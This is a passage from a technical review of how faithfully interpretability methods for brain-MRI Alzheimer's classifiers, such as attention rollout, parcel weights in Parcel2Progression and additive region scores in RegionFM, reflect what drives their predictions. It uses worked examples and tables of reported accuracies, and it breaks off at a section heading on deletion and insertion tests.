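Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the attention back through all the layers to the original input. For each layer, software averages the attention weights over the heads (parallel sets of attention weights) to get a table *W*. It then mixes in an equal share of each token's old content, to allow for the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

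*A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*

Rollout = *A*(last layer) × … × *A*(layer 2) × *A*(layer 1)

*I* is the identity matrix, in which every token keeps only its own content. Suppose a model has two layers and two patches, one in the hippocampus and one in a ventricle. In the first layer, 80% of the hippocampus token's attention goes to the ventricle token, and 60% of the ventricle token's attention goes to itself. After averaging with each token's old content, the hippocampus token is 40% ventricle and the ventricle token is 80% ventricle. In the second layer, 20% of the hippocampus token's attention goes to the ventricle token, so after averaging, 90% of its content comes from itself and 10% from the ventricle token. Rollout puts the ventricle's share of the final hippocampus token at 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 44%, compared with 20% from the last layer's attention alone.

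In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the blanking test from 0.29 to 0.71. The improvement was much smaller for a model that judged the sentiment of sentences, where the correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

Rollout is still an approximation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) points out that it follows the attention weights but ignores the value vectors and the small networks between layers, so it doesn't track exactly what each token contains. Rollout also isn't specific to a diagnosis. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that it estimates how much each patch feeds into the class token, regardless of which class has the highest logit. A rollout map therefore can't separate evidence for Alzheimer's disease from evidence against it.

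Results on medical images are mixed. On pictures of foot ulcers, *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) found rollout slightly more faithful than Grad-CAM but less well centred on the wound. On blood cells and breast ultrasound, *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that Grad-CAM gave the most faithful maps, while a version of rollout that uses gradients gave more scattered ones. The model's starting weights can matter as much as the attribution method. Chung and colleagues trained the same transformer to detect colon polyps from different starting weights. Two of the resulting models were 99.6% to 99.7% accurate, but the brightest point of the last layer's attention map fell inside the box that medical experts had drawn around the polyp in 96% of test images for one model and 36% for the other.

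### How Parcel2Progression works

Venkatesh and colleagues designed Parcel2Progression to prevent mixing between regions. From a single scan, it reaches a diagnosis in six steps:

1. **Patches.** Software warps the scan to fit a standard brain and cuts it into 14,812 cubes, each 8 mm wide. About 6,300 of them contain brain. A small network turns the 512 brightness values in each cube into a token of 768 numbers and adds the cube's position.
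2. **Parcels.** The Harvard-Oxford atlas gives each brain patch a degree of membership in each of 69 parcels. A patch on a border might be 70% hippocampus and 30% amygdala. It then joins both parcels.
3. **Attention.** A 12-layer transformer processes each parcel separately. Patches in the hippocampus parcel exchange information with each other and with no other patches.
4. **Pooling.** The model combines the patches in each parcel into one region token. For each of the 768 entries, it squares the patches' values, averages the squares and takes the square root. Values of 1 and 7 give 5, where an ordinary average would give 4, so strong responses count for more. A final step puts all the region tokens on a similar scale.
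5. **Weights.** A small network, the parcel scorer, computes one number from each region token, and softmax turns the 69 numbers into weights *α*ₚ.
6. **Diagnosis.** The model adds up the region tokens *z*ₚ, each multiplied by its weight, to get one vector for the scan, *s* = Σₚ *α*ₚ*z*ₚ. Another small network turns *s* into the logits.

During training, the model ignores a random 10% of parcels each time, so that it doesn't come to depend on just a few.

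The separation between parcels isn't perfect. Step 2 uses the degrees of membership only to decide which patches belong to a parcel, so a patch that is 30% hippocampus is treated the same as one that is 100%. If the hippocampus is about 10 mm across, an 8 mm patch will rarely fit entirely inside it. Most of the patches that contribute to the "hippocampus" weight therefore also contain amygdala, ventricle or other tissue.

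The model relies heavily on these border patches. When Venkatesh and colleagues assigned every patch to its single most likely parcel, balanced accuracy for Alzheimer's disease against healthy controls fell from 84.2% to 72.8%. They attribute the drop to losing useful anatomical information at the borders, which is plausible because atrophy shows there. But this means the model performs best when neighbouring regions share evidence, and a reader can't tell from the weights which neighbour the evidence came from.

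Parcel2Progression can also use several scans of the same person. One version combines the parcels within each scan and then compares scans. Another follows each parcel over time and then weights the parcels, so its weights apply to each parcel's changes over the years, which may be closer to what a neurologist wants to know. The first version has a balanced accuracy of 89.2%, and the second 88.3%.

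### Why grouping has to come before attention

Grouping patches into parcels before they exchange information keeps evidence from other regions out of each region's token, apart from the sharing at borders. If all the patches exchanged information first, the hippocampus token could contain evidence from the ventricles. A weight of 0.9 on that token would then correctly describe the scorer's calculation, but the name "hippocampus" would be wrong.

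Venkatesh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They say that if grouping comes last, different sets of region weights can produce the same scan vector, so training can't find the right ones. Their example has four patches and two parcels that share the third patch. If *y*₁ to *y*₄ are the patch tokens after global attention, the scan vector is:

*s* = *α*₁*y*₁ + *α*₁*y*₂ + (*α*₁ + *α*₂)*y*₃ + *α*₂*y*₄

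The shared patch's contribution to *s* depends only on the sum of the two weights, but *y*₁ is multiplied by *α*₁ alone and *y*₄ by *α*₂ alone, so the weights aren't ambiguous. Because they add up to 1, two different pairs of weights can give the same *s* only if the two parcels have identical pooled vectors. Global attention makes tokens more alike, so the pooled vectors could be nearly identical in practice, but the argument doesn't show that they must be.

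The researchers tested the order of the steps, along with other parts of the design, by changing them one at a time and retraining the model:

| Version | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full single-scan model | 84.2% | 0.91 |
| Ordinary 3D vision transformer | 78.1% | 0.84 |
| 69 blocks of neighbouring patches instead of parcels | 77.2% | 0.84 |
| Anatomical parcels, all weighted equally | 76.0% | 0.81 |
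| 69 random groups of patches | 57.8% | 0.70 |
| Anatomical parcels, grouped after global attention | 53.2% | 0.66 |

The improvement comes from combining anatomical grouping with learned weights. The version with anatomical grouping but equal weights does slightly worse than the ordinary transformer. The version with blocks also has learned weights, which don't help much on their own. The full model leads the ordinary transformer by 6 points, and each model's results had a standard deviation of almost 4 points across the five test groups.

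Late grouping scored 53.2%, barely better than guessing. This is more likely a failure of training than a result of the weights spreading thinly over all the parcels, which is the explanation Venkatesh and colleagues suggest. In their own formula, perfectly equal weights would make the late-grouping model simply average all the brain patches. An ordinary transformer that averages its patches scored 78.5%, so the information needed for the diagnosis survives global attention.

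Another of their results supports this reading. One version for repeated scans groups patches into regions, then lets the regions from all visits exchange information. It reached 87.4% accuracy, about one percentage point below the version that keeps the regions separate until the end. Mixing the regions lowers that model's accuracy only slightly, but it leaves no weight that reflects a single region alone.

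### A finer atlas

A model built from region tokens must be retrained if a researcher switches atlases, because the atlas determines which patches exchange information. The post-hoc approach doesn't require retraining. Venkatesh and colleagues used the Neuromorphometrics atlas, which has 136 parcels. They ruled out AAL3 and another popular atlas because both leave out relevant structures such as the ventricles.

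With 136 parcels, the single-scan model's balanced accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.2%, and its AUROC from 0.91 to 0.84. Balanced accuracy in predicting which people with MCI would develop dementia fell from 66.5% to 62.1%. The researchers think smaller parcels contain too few patches to learn from, and a finer atlas would need more training data. A neurologist who wants finer regions may therefore have to accept a less accurate model.

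This comparison covers accuracy but not the weights, so we don't know whether the two versions rely on the same anatomy. This is worth checking because, in the depression study described earlier, two equally accurate models produced very different lists of regions.

Performance also depends on how well the scans are aligned. Shifting them by one voxel lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.88, and rotating them by two degrees lowered it to 0.89. Misalignment here can affect the diagnosis as well as the region scores, unlike with a post-hoc heatmap, so serious errors are at least easier to notice.

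### An earlier design with overlapping regions

Jiang and Miao (2024), in *Anatomy-Aware Gating Network for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, built region vectors from a convolutional network that processes the whole brain and produces a feature map aligned with the atlas. The model averages the features inside each region and passes the result through further small networks. It then gives each region a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on), adds up the gated region vectors and classifies the sum.

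Parcel2Progression uses softmax weights, so it can only give the hippocampus more weight by taking weight from other regions, while the gating network can switch on any number of regions. It switched on more regions for telling patients from healthy people than for predicting who would progress from MCI to dementia. Jiang and Miao think this is because atrophy is so widespread in patients that almost any region separates them from healthy people.

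The regions with the highest average gates on the first task were the amygdala, the hippocampus and the posterior parahippocampal gyrus (all 0.998), followed by the posterior inferior temporal gyrus (0.992) and the thalamus (0.985). These are sensible regions, but multiplying their vectors by such similar gates scales them almost equally, so any real difference in their influence must come from the vectors. Training also settled on a fixed set of regions, which suggests that the gates describe the task better than they describe a particular patient.

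The regions also overlap, because each point in the feature map contains information from the surrounding voxels. This helps when the atlas is slightly misplaced, but Jiang and Miao acknowledge that it can cause "some feature leakage across regions". Six layers of 3 × 3 × 3 filters, the depth of their basic network, would reach six voxels in every direction. If each voxel is 1 mm wide, the edge of the hippocampus region could contain information from 6 mm inside the ventricle.

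Jiang and Miao report a balanced accuracy of 90.3% in distinguishing patients from healthy people. When Venkatesh and colleagues retrained the gating network on their own, larger selection of ADNI scans, it reached 81.8%, compared with 84.2% for Parcel2Progression. So accuracies from different papers can't be compared directly, even when the scans come from the same cohort.

### Can a model's attention count as evidence if researchers steered it?

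V, Padhye and colleagues (2025), in *Rel-SA*, took a more direct approach. They gave a vision transformer a list of regions that Alzheimer's disease is known to affect. The list has 50 regions from the AAL3 atlas and 31 from an atlas of white matter. Each patch *i* gets a relevance *S*ᵢ, which is higher if the patch lies in one of these regions, and the model adds a bonus to the attention between relevant patches. Leaving out a scaling step, the formula is:

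*a*ᵢⱼ = softmax over *j* of (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d* + β*S*ᵢ*S*ⱼ)

Suppose β is 1, relevant patches have *S* = 1 and all others have *S* = 0.5. The model compares a relevant patch with two patches that match it equally well, one relevant and one not. The bonus changes their weights from 0.5 each to 0.62 for the relevant patch and 0.38 for the other. This difference exists before the model has processed any patient data, and it can build up over many layers.

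The change adds only 24 parameters. V and colleagues report that it raised accuracy from 79.9% to 83.2% on ADNI and from 82.8% to 87.4% on an Australian cohort. This is some evidence that the listed regions are useful for diagnosis, though a good control would be to give the bonus to randomly chosen regions of the same size.

The attention maps are much weaker evidence. If a rollout map from this model highlights the hippocampus, the bonus may be the reason. To learn anything about the patient, a reader would need to know how much the map differs from the one the bonus alone would produce. The map also can't independently confirm that the model has discovered the known pattern of the disease, because the researchers supplied that pattern.

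Even attention that researchers didn't steer can look right without being informative. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (2026) tested several models' attention on head scans with labels showing which slices contained bleeding. The learned attention picked out those slices no better than a bell curve that was centred on the middle slice and identical for every patient.

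Researchers can still steer attention and test it fairly if they measure its location and its faithfulness separately. *CAMAL* (2026) uses outlines of objects to improve attention. It measures how well the attention overlaps with the outlines, and separately measures how the prediction changes when parts of the image are removed or inserted. Only the second measurement bears on faithfulness. Parcel2Progression has less of this problem because one scorer rates all 69 parcels, and none gets a bonus for being a known site of disease.

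### A weight is not a contribution

The weighted sum in Parcel2Progression comes from multiple instance learning, in which a model learns from one label for a whole set of items, such as the patches of a tissue slide. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) introduced attention weights for combining the items, and presented them as a way to see how much each item contributes to the label. However, *GCE-MIL* (2026) points out that training optimises the weights only for accurate classification, not for the quality of the evidence. *ReaMIL* (2026) adds that items with high weights may not be enough to reproduce the prediction, and that items with low weights may also be predictive.

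Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose Parcel2Progression had a linear classifier at the end, which multiplies each entry of the scan vector by a fixed number and adds up the results. The logit would then be:

*h* = constant + Σₚ *α*ₚ*v*ₚ

Here *v*ₚ is the parcel score, the amount that the classifier would add to the logit if region *p* had all the weight. Region *p* contributes *α*ₚ*v*ₚ. For a model with two regions and a constant of zero:

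| | Weight | Parcel score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Region B | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.60 |

Region A has the higher weight, but region B accounts for 83% of the 0.72 logit, so a doctor who saw only the weights would wrongly pick region A.

The weights also don't show whether a region raises or lowers the logit. If region B's parcel score were −1.5, all the weights would stay the same, including region B's 0.4, but its contribution would be −0.60 and the logit would be −0.48, which favours the healthy label. The weights aren't specific to a diagnosis either, because the model uses the same set to compute the logits for both "Alzheimer's disease" and "healthy". A high weight on the hippocampus could mean that it looks shrunken or that it looks normal.

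Even the contributions don't show how the prediction would change if a region were left out. The weights must add up to 1, so leaving out region A raises region B's weight from 0.4 to 1 and the Alzheimer's disease logit from 0.72 to 1.5. The logit rises even though region A contributed +0.12, because region A was taking weight away from the stronger evidence in region B.

The real Parcel2Progression ends in a nonlinear network instead of a linear classifier, so even the split into 0.12 and 0.60 is no longer exact. Suppose the network subtracts 0.5 from the total and replaces negative results with zero. The total of 0.72 becomes a logit of 0.22. Setting region A's term to zero lowers the logit by 0.12, and setting region B's to zero lowers it by 0.22. These effects add up to 0.34, more than the entire logit. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*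 (2025) likewise notes that nonlinear steps allow patches with low attention to contribute substantially.

Venkatesh and colleagues partly deal with the lack of sign and class. The "parcel saliency" in their figures is the weight multiplied by the gradient of the chosen diagnosis's logit with respect to the number that the scorer gave the region. Negative results are set to zero, and the rest are rescaled to add up to 1. The resulting saliency is specific to a diagnosis, but it still isn't a contribution. In the two-region example with a linear classifier, raising region A's number would take weight away from region B and lower the logit. Region A's gradient is therefore negative, and its saliency is 0, while region B's is 1. Region A thus gets 60% by weight, 17% by contribution and 0% by saliency.

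Venkatesh and colleagues also compare these saliencies with attention rollout heatmaps. The two mostly highlight the same plausible regions, which they treat as strong evidence of faithfulness. But they make the heatmaps by multiplying each patch's rollout value by the weights of the parcels it belongs to, and the saliencies contain the same weights, so some agreement is guaranteed however the model reached its diagnosis. Their test on artificial images, where the highest weights usually fell on the altered parcels, is better evidence. An additive model has no gap between weight and contribution, because its logit is a sum of regional terms.

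## Can region contributions be made to add up exactly to the prediction?

Researchers can fairly easily build a model whose regional contributions add up exactly to the logit. It is harder to make each contribution depend only on the region it is labeled with. In brain MRI, the models that come closest to doing both have usually lost some accuracy.

### How RegionFM computes a prediction

RegionFM, the additive model that Zhang and Tang designed, gives each region its own copy of the scan with the rest of the brain wiped out. It works in five steps:

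1. **Regions.** Segmentation software labels the regions in the patient's scan. The model can use every label separately or merge them into 15 groups, such as the left medial temporal lobe or the ventricles.
2. **Volumes.** For each region, software copies the scan, leaves that region untouched and gives every other brain voxel the region's average brightness. If the hippocampus has an average brightness of 90, its copy shows a hippocampus inside a brain-shaped block of uniform grey at 90.
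3. **Encoding.** An encoder, which is a network that other researchers have already trained on a large collection of brain scans, turns each copy into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image. Zhang and Tang keep the encoder frozen, meaning that they don't train it any further.
4. **Standardisation.** From each number in the embedding, software subtracts the average over the training participants, then divides by the standard deviation.
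5. **Scores.** Each region has its own weights, which the model learns in training. The region's score is the weighted sum of its standardised numbers, and the logit is the sum of all the scores plus a constant.

In symbols, if *z*ᵣⱼ is the *j*th number in the embedding of region *r*, with average *μ*ᵣⱼ, standard deviation *σ*ᵣⱼ and weight *w*ᵣⱼ:

*s*ᵣ = Σⱼ *w*ᵣⱼ × (*z*ᵣⱼ − *μ*ᵣⱼ) / *σ*ᵣⱼ

*h* = *b* + Σᵣ *s*ᵣ

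Suppose the embedding of the left medial temporal lobe has just two numbers, 5.0 and 0.4. The training averages are 3.0 and 0.5, and the standard deviations are 1.0 and 0.2, so the standardised numbers are 2.0 and −0.5. With weights of 0.5 and 0.4, the region scores 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Adding some invented scores for other regions gives the prediction:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Left medial temporal | +0.8 |
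| Lateral temporal | +0.6 |
| Ventricles | +0.5 |
| Cerebellum | −0.2 |
| Constant | −0.3 |
| Logit | 1.4 |

A logit of 1.4 corresponds to a probability of 80%. Removing the left medial temporal term, which contributes 0.8, would lower the logit to 0.6 and the probability to 65%. The contributions add up only on the logit scale. Subtracting the same 0.8 from a logit of 4.0 would lower the probability from 98% to 96%.

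This design closes the gap between weight and contribution, and it also avoids the mixing at region borders that affects Parcel2Progression. The encoder processes each region's volume separately, so if the segmentation is right, its summary of the hippocampus can't include tissue from the ventricles.

A score of zero means that a region scores the same as the average training participant's, not that it is healthy. Standardisation gives that average participant a score of zero in every region, and so a logit equal to the constant. In the larger of Zhang and Tang's two datasets, half the participants have dementia, so the average participant is midway between a typical patient and a typical healthy person. Suppose healthy people average −0.5 for the left medial temporal lobe and patients average +0.5. The patient above, at +0.8, is then 1.3 above a typical healthy person. If 80% of the training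 participants had been healthy and the model had otherwise learned the same thing, the same lobe would have scored +1.1, the constant would have been 0.3 lower, and the probability would still have been 80%.

Zhang and Tang's group results don't depend on the zero point, because subtracting each region's average score in controls from its average in patients cancels it out. A doctor reading one patient's table would need to see typical healthy scores beside it. She would also need to know which regions the software failed to find, because the model gives a missing region a score of zero, as if it were average.

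### The cost in accuracy

Zhang and Tang tested RegionFM on two datasets. One, from the US National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), has 552 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 552 controls. The other, OASIS-1, has 93 people with cognitive impairment and 133 controls. The best results came from an encoder called Neuro-JEPA, which Huang, Chen and colleagues trained on 1.55 million clinical brain scans (*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, 2026).

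These are the average AUROCs over five random splits of the data, with standard deviations:

| Model | NACC | OASIS-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scan, encoder trained further | 0.938 ± 0.023 | 0.760 ± 0.086 |
| Whole scan, frozen encoder | 0.925 ± 0.023 | 0.683 ± 0.101 |
| RegionFM, 15 groups (14 on OASIS-1) | 0.848 ± 0.017 | 0.730 ± 0.112 |
| RegionFM, individual regions | 0.659 ± 0.025 | 0.556 ± 0.173 |

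Zhang and Tang conclude that the grouped version "can approach" the performance of further training on whole scans. The OASIS-1 results support this only weakly. The gap is 0.03 and the standard deviations are about 0.1, so the data don't show a difference between the two models, but they don't rule out a large one either. The claim is too strong for NACC. There, the whole-scan model ranks a random patient and a random healthy person in the wrong order about 6% of the time, compared with about 15% for the grouped version. That gap of 0.09 is several times the spread between splits.

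On NACC, freezing the encoder lowers accuracy by only 0.013. Splitting the brain into 15 groups lowers it by another 0.077, and splitting it into 95 regions lowers it by a further 0.189. On OASIS-1, the version with individual regions must have done worse than guessing on at least one of the five splits, because five results above 0.5 couldn't average 0.556 and vary that much.

Zhang and Tang don't test why individual regions do so badly, but there are two likely reasons. First, there are many weights to learn from few people. If each embedding has 768 numbers, which is usual for this type of encoder, 95 regions need about 73,000 weights, and the whole NACC dataset has 1,104 people. Second, the encoder gets images unlike any brain scan. A hippocampus of 4,000 voxels is about 0.3% of a brain of 1.2 million, so an image showing only the hippocampus is nearly all flat grey.

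Results with another encoder, BrainIAC, suggest that the strange images produced by blanking matter. BrainIAC's AUROC on NACC falls only from 0.721 for whole scans to 0.675 for individual regions when both use the frozen encoder, whereas Neuro-JEPA's falls from 0.925 to 0.659. The two encoders are about the same size, so having too many weights should hurt both. Neuro-JEPA's embeddings may therefore be particularly sensitive to blanking, although its AUROC also had further to fall.

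Other additive models have done much better than RegionFM. *A next-generation, histological atlas of the human brain* reports a linear classifier that used only the volumes of brain regions, corrected for age and head size. Its score is also a sum of one term per region plus a constant. On 383 people from ADNI, it reached an AUROC of 0.911 with volumes from standard software and 0.953 with volumes from a more detailed atlas. These results show that an exact sum can go with high accuracy, but they come from a different cohort, so they don't prove that the same classifier would beat RegionFM on NACC. The classifier's main drawback is that it ignores everything about a region except its size.

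With *GL-ICNN*, Kang, Jiskoot and colleagues (2025) tried to keep more of the image. Their model cuts the brain into patches and uses a separate convolutional network for each one, plus another for the whole scan. A set of decision trees turns each network's output into a term, and the terms add up to the logit. On ADNI, the model separated patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.956, compared with 0.904 for an additive model that used only volumes. With a linear layer in place of the trees, the AUC was 0.883. Scoring each region linearly may therefore be part of RegionFM's problem too.

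GL-ICNN's AUC did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary networks Kang and colleagues trained for comparison. But they tested on only a tenth of the 855 people, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. The whole-scan term also weakens the explanation, because whatever it adds to the logit doesn't belong to any region.

### What an exact sum leaves open

A table of region contributions can add up exactly to the prediction and still mislead a reader about where the evidence came from. The problems below follow from how RegionFM works. Zhang and Tang didn't test for them, so nobody knows how large they are in practice.

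The region's shape and size remain visible in its volume because the untouched region has texture and the grey around it has none. The encoder can therefore detect shrinkage, but any mistake the software makes in outlining the region can also change the score.

In work on ordinary photographs, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a blanked-out area can reveal an image's class on its own, and *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) treats the shape of an object's mask as a useful clue to what the object was. An engineer could measure this effect in RegionFM by filling the region with a slightly different flat grey and checking how much of the score remains.

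**The brain's outline is visible too.** Software fills in only the voxels inside the brain, so all 15 volumes contain the outline of the patient's whole brain. This could help the encoder judge the size of the hippocampus relative to the head, but it also means the score for the cerebellum could include evidence from the surface of the frontal lobes. In the earlier example of a hospital whose software trimmed patients' brains differently, RegionFM could learn the trimming from any of its volumes and divide the effect among named regions. The scores would still add up exactly to the prediction.

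**Correlated regions can share the credit in many ways.** Suppose the left and right hippocampus always shrink by the same amount in the training data. A patient has a standardised shrinkage of 1.5 on both sides. Three additive models could give her these scores:

| Model | Left hippocampus | Right hippocampus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the left | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Uses both equally | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
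| Doubles the left and subtracts the right | 3.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

All three models make the same predictions for everyone in the training data, so they can't be ranked by their accuracy. A neurologist would draw very different conclusions from the three tables, and the last one seems to show that a shrunken right hippocampus is evidence against the disease. Yet each table is faithful to its model. The models' predictions would differ only for a patient whose left and right hippocampi had shrunk by different amounts. For a shrinkage of 2 on the left and 1 on the right, they would predict 2, 1.5 and 3.

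Statisticians call this problem concurvity. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) finds it in housing data, where the average number of rooms and the average number of bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8. The paper explains that the data determine the sum of the two terms well, but not the individual terms. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the problem is guaranteed in a linear model with more features than observations. RegionFM is such a model, because with embeddings of 768 numbers, even the grouped version has 11,520 features, about ten times the number of people in NACC.

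Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show how this can happen. They generated artificial data in which three of seven variables directly affected the outcome. An additive model that used those three had an average test error of 0.528. When they replaced one of the three with a variable that had no direct effect, the error was 0.539. A researcher who had only the second model could easily conclude that the wrong variable mattered.

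One remedy is to penalise the model during training when its terms are correlated. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023), this penalty helped additive models find the right three variables in similar artificial data. Zhang, Martinelli and John object that if two inputs are identical, the penalty makes the model pick one of them arbitrarily. They recommend giving experts several equally good models instead of one. For RegionFM, that could mean training it many times and reporting a range for each region. If the left hippocampus ranged from 0 to 3, a neurologist would at least know not to rely on the exact number. Adding the contributions of the two sides would also help, because their sum is 1.5 in all three tables.

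### Exact sums over patches

RegionFM processes each region separately before adding up their contributions. Contributions can also add up exactly to the prediction in a model that first lets the parts of an image exchange information, and this seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all.

Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, changed the last step of a vision transformer. Instead of using the class token, SAP-ViT gives each patch token *e*ᵢ from the last layer a softmax weight *α*ᵢ, adds up the weighted tokens and applies a linear classifier. The logit for diagnosis *c* is then:

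*h*(*c*) = *b*(*c*) + Σᵢ *α*ᵢ × (*w*(*c*) · *e*ᵢ)

Here *w*(*c*) contains the classifier's weights for that diagnosis. Each patch's contribution has a sign and is specific to a diagnosis, unlike the weights in Parcel2Progression. An earlier pathology model, Additive MIL, used an exact split of this kind, according to *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*.

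SAP-ViT's training also includes a penalty proportional to the entropy of the patch weights, −Σ *α*ᵢ ln *α*ᵢ, which encourages the model to rely on a few patches. For four patches, the entropy is 1.39 if the weights are equal and 0.17 if one patch has a weight of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each.

The model was more accurate than an ordinary vision transformer on all four datasets that Zhang and colleagues tried. Its accuracy was 99.3% versus 97.3% on brain tumour MRI, 87.8% versus 78.0% on breast ultrasound, and 2 to 3 percentage points higher on two sets of chest X-rays.

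But the exact split applies to the last layer's tokens, and by then each token has absorbed information from other patches. The researchers therefore train a second tool to trace the evidence back to the image:

1. The tool selects the patches with the highest weights.
2. For each one, a small network takes the patch's token from before the first layer and its token from after the last layer. From these it estimates a context vector, which should represent what the token has picked up from elsewhere.
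3. The tool measures how similar the context vector is to every patch's original token, and adds up these similarities to make a heatmap.

Zhang and colleagues describe this mapping as approximate and say that it doesn't guarantee each patch's true causal contribution. The formulas also show that the tool selects patches by weight rather than contribution, so the heatmap is the same whichever diagnosis the reader asks about. The reader therefore can't see whether a patch counted for or against a particular diagnosis, which was the main advantage of the exact split.

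The other reason is that the researchers train the tool to make a patch's context vector similar to that same patch's original token, although the vector is supposed to represent information from elsewhere. If this training worked perfectly, each selected patch would match itself best, wherever its information had come from. Similarity is also a poor guide to where information came from, because two patches can look alike without either having influenced the other.

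The heatmaps still did fairly well when Zhang and colleagues tested them. They inserted the highest-scored patches into a masked image, deleted them from the full image, and subtracted the deletion result from the insertion result, so higher scores are better. SAP-ViT averaged 0.216 over the four datasets, compared with 0.132 for attention rollout and 0.131 for Grad-CAM. However, SAP-ViT scored below both on one of the chest X-ray datasets, which showed pneumonia. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that relies on a few patches may miss evidence spread over the lungs. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because rollout and Grad-CAM explained the ordinary transformer, so differences in the scores may partly come from the models rather than the explanation methods.

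A further experiment shows that an exact sum guarantees little about the image. All three versions tested computed the logit as an exact sum over last-layer tokens, but their scores on brain tumours differed. The full version scored 0.333, the version without the penalty for using many patches scored −0.060, and the version without the training reward for similar vectors scored 0.087.

Djoumessi and Berens (2025) took a simpler approach with convolutional networks. An ordinary network such as ResNet-50 averages its final grid of features over the whole image, then applies a linear classifier. *Soft-CAM* applies the classifier to each cell of the grid first and then averages the results, so the logit is the average of a map of evidence. On chest X-rays, ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.988 for pneumonia before the change and 0.983 after it. On photographs of the retina, the AUC was 0.923 before and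 0.926 after.

The change is unlikely to reduce ResNet-50's performance much. Suppose a grid has two cells with features (1, 0) and (0, 3), and the classifier's weights are 2 and 1. Averaging the features first gives (0.5, 1.5) and a logit of 2.5. Classifying each cell first gives logits of 2 and 3, which also average 2.5. The two orders always give the same logit, so an ordinary ResNet-50 already has an exact sum over its cells, and SoftCAM displays it. The differences in AUC must come from training.

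SoftCAM's cells have the same weakness as SAP-ViT's tokens, in that each takes in a large area of the image. Djoumessi and Berens acknowledge that their maps are coarse, with a typical grid of 16 × 16. Pooling such a map over an atlas would give region scores that add up to the logit, but a region's score would depend on more than that region.

In these studies, computing the prediction as a sum of region contributions reduces accuracy only a little, but analysing each region without the others can reduce it a lot. The size of this loss may depend on the type of image, since a disease that shows clearly in one small patch should be easier to recognise without the rest. MedicalPatchNet, for example, classifies each patch of a chest X-ray separately.

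### Is it worth losing accuracy for an exact explanation?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for building explanations into models. It argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equal to the model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right for 90% of patients, a doctor can't tell which patients are in the other 10%.

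Rudin also points out that people often need to combine a prediction with information the model doesn't have. An additive model makes this easier. If a neurologist knows that an old injury, not Alzheimer's disease, damaged the patient's lateral temporal lobe in the RegionFM example, she can subtract the lobe's +0.6. The logit falls to 0.8 and the probability to 69%. This correction is rough, because it treats the lobe as average and the injury may have affected other regions' scores too. But she couldn't make even a rough correction this way with a heatmap that doesn't add up to the logit.

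Rudin calls the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate "a myth", particularly for data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Researchers gained more by using interpretable models to find and correct mistakes in the data. The linear classifier that reached 0.953 with regional volumes supports this argument, since volumes are meaningful features.

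Evidence from medical imaging as a whole is less favorable to interpretable models. *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* (Singh, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies and found that interpretable models had AUCs about 0.06 to 0.07 lower than those of black boxes. Singh and colleagues suggest that this may be a fundamental limit, but results varied a lot between studies, and models like SoftCAM show no consistent loss. The paper's figures also need some caution, because it gives the fidelity of LIME, an explanation method, as 0.81 in one place and 30–40% in another.

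Researchers also tend to play down the loss in accuracy. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.90 for an interpretable pathology model and 0.96 for the black box, and calls this "little accuracy cost". At those scores, the interpretable model wrongly ranks 10% of pairs of positive and negative cases, compared with 4% for the black box.

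The strongest argument against accepting such losses in accuracy is that the extra errors harm patients. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) asked 36 members of the British public to weigh accuracy against explanation over five days, with evidence from experts. Participants chose between a fully explained system that was less accurate than human experts, a partly explained one that was about as accurate, and an unexplained one that was more accurate. For diagnosing strokes, 86% chose the unexplained system, compared with 92% for matching kidneys to patients and only 22% for criminal justice.

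Other patients answered differently in dermatology surveys described in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*. Explainability counted for 26.6% of their preferences and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. About 42% said they wouldn't rely on an AI system if neither they nor their doctor could trace its decisions. Unlike the British juries, the surveys didn't force a direct choice between explainability and accuracy, which may explain much of the difference.

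The juries' choice was also easier than a hospital's, because they could take the accuracy figures the organisers gave them as given. A hospital has an AUROC from a research dataset and doesn't know whether it will hold for its own patients. If the whole-scan model got its 0.938 partly from a shortcut, its real advantage over RegionFM could be smaller than 0.09, and an explanation might help someone discover this. But the explanation would have to reveal the shortcut, and RegionFM's table might not show one that involves the outline of the brain.

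If a hospital tried to avoid the choice by showing the whole-scan model's probability with RegionFM's table underneath, the table would describe the calculation of a different model, which might even give a different diagnosis.

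## How can one test whether a highlighted region drove the prediction?

One can test whether a region drove a prediction by changing the region, rerunning the model and measuring how much the prediction changes. The difficult parts are choosing what to replace the region with and accounting for other regions that contain the same evidence.

### Deletion and insertion

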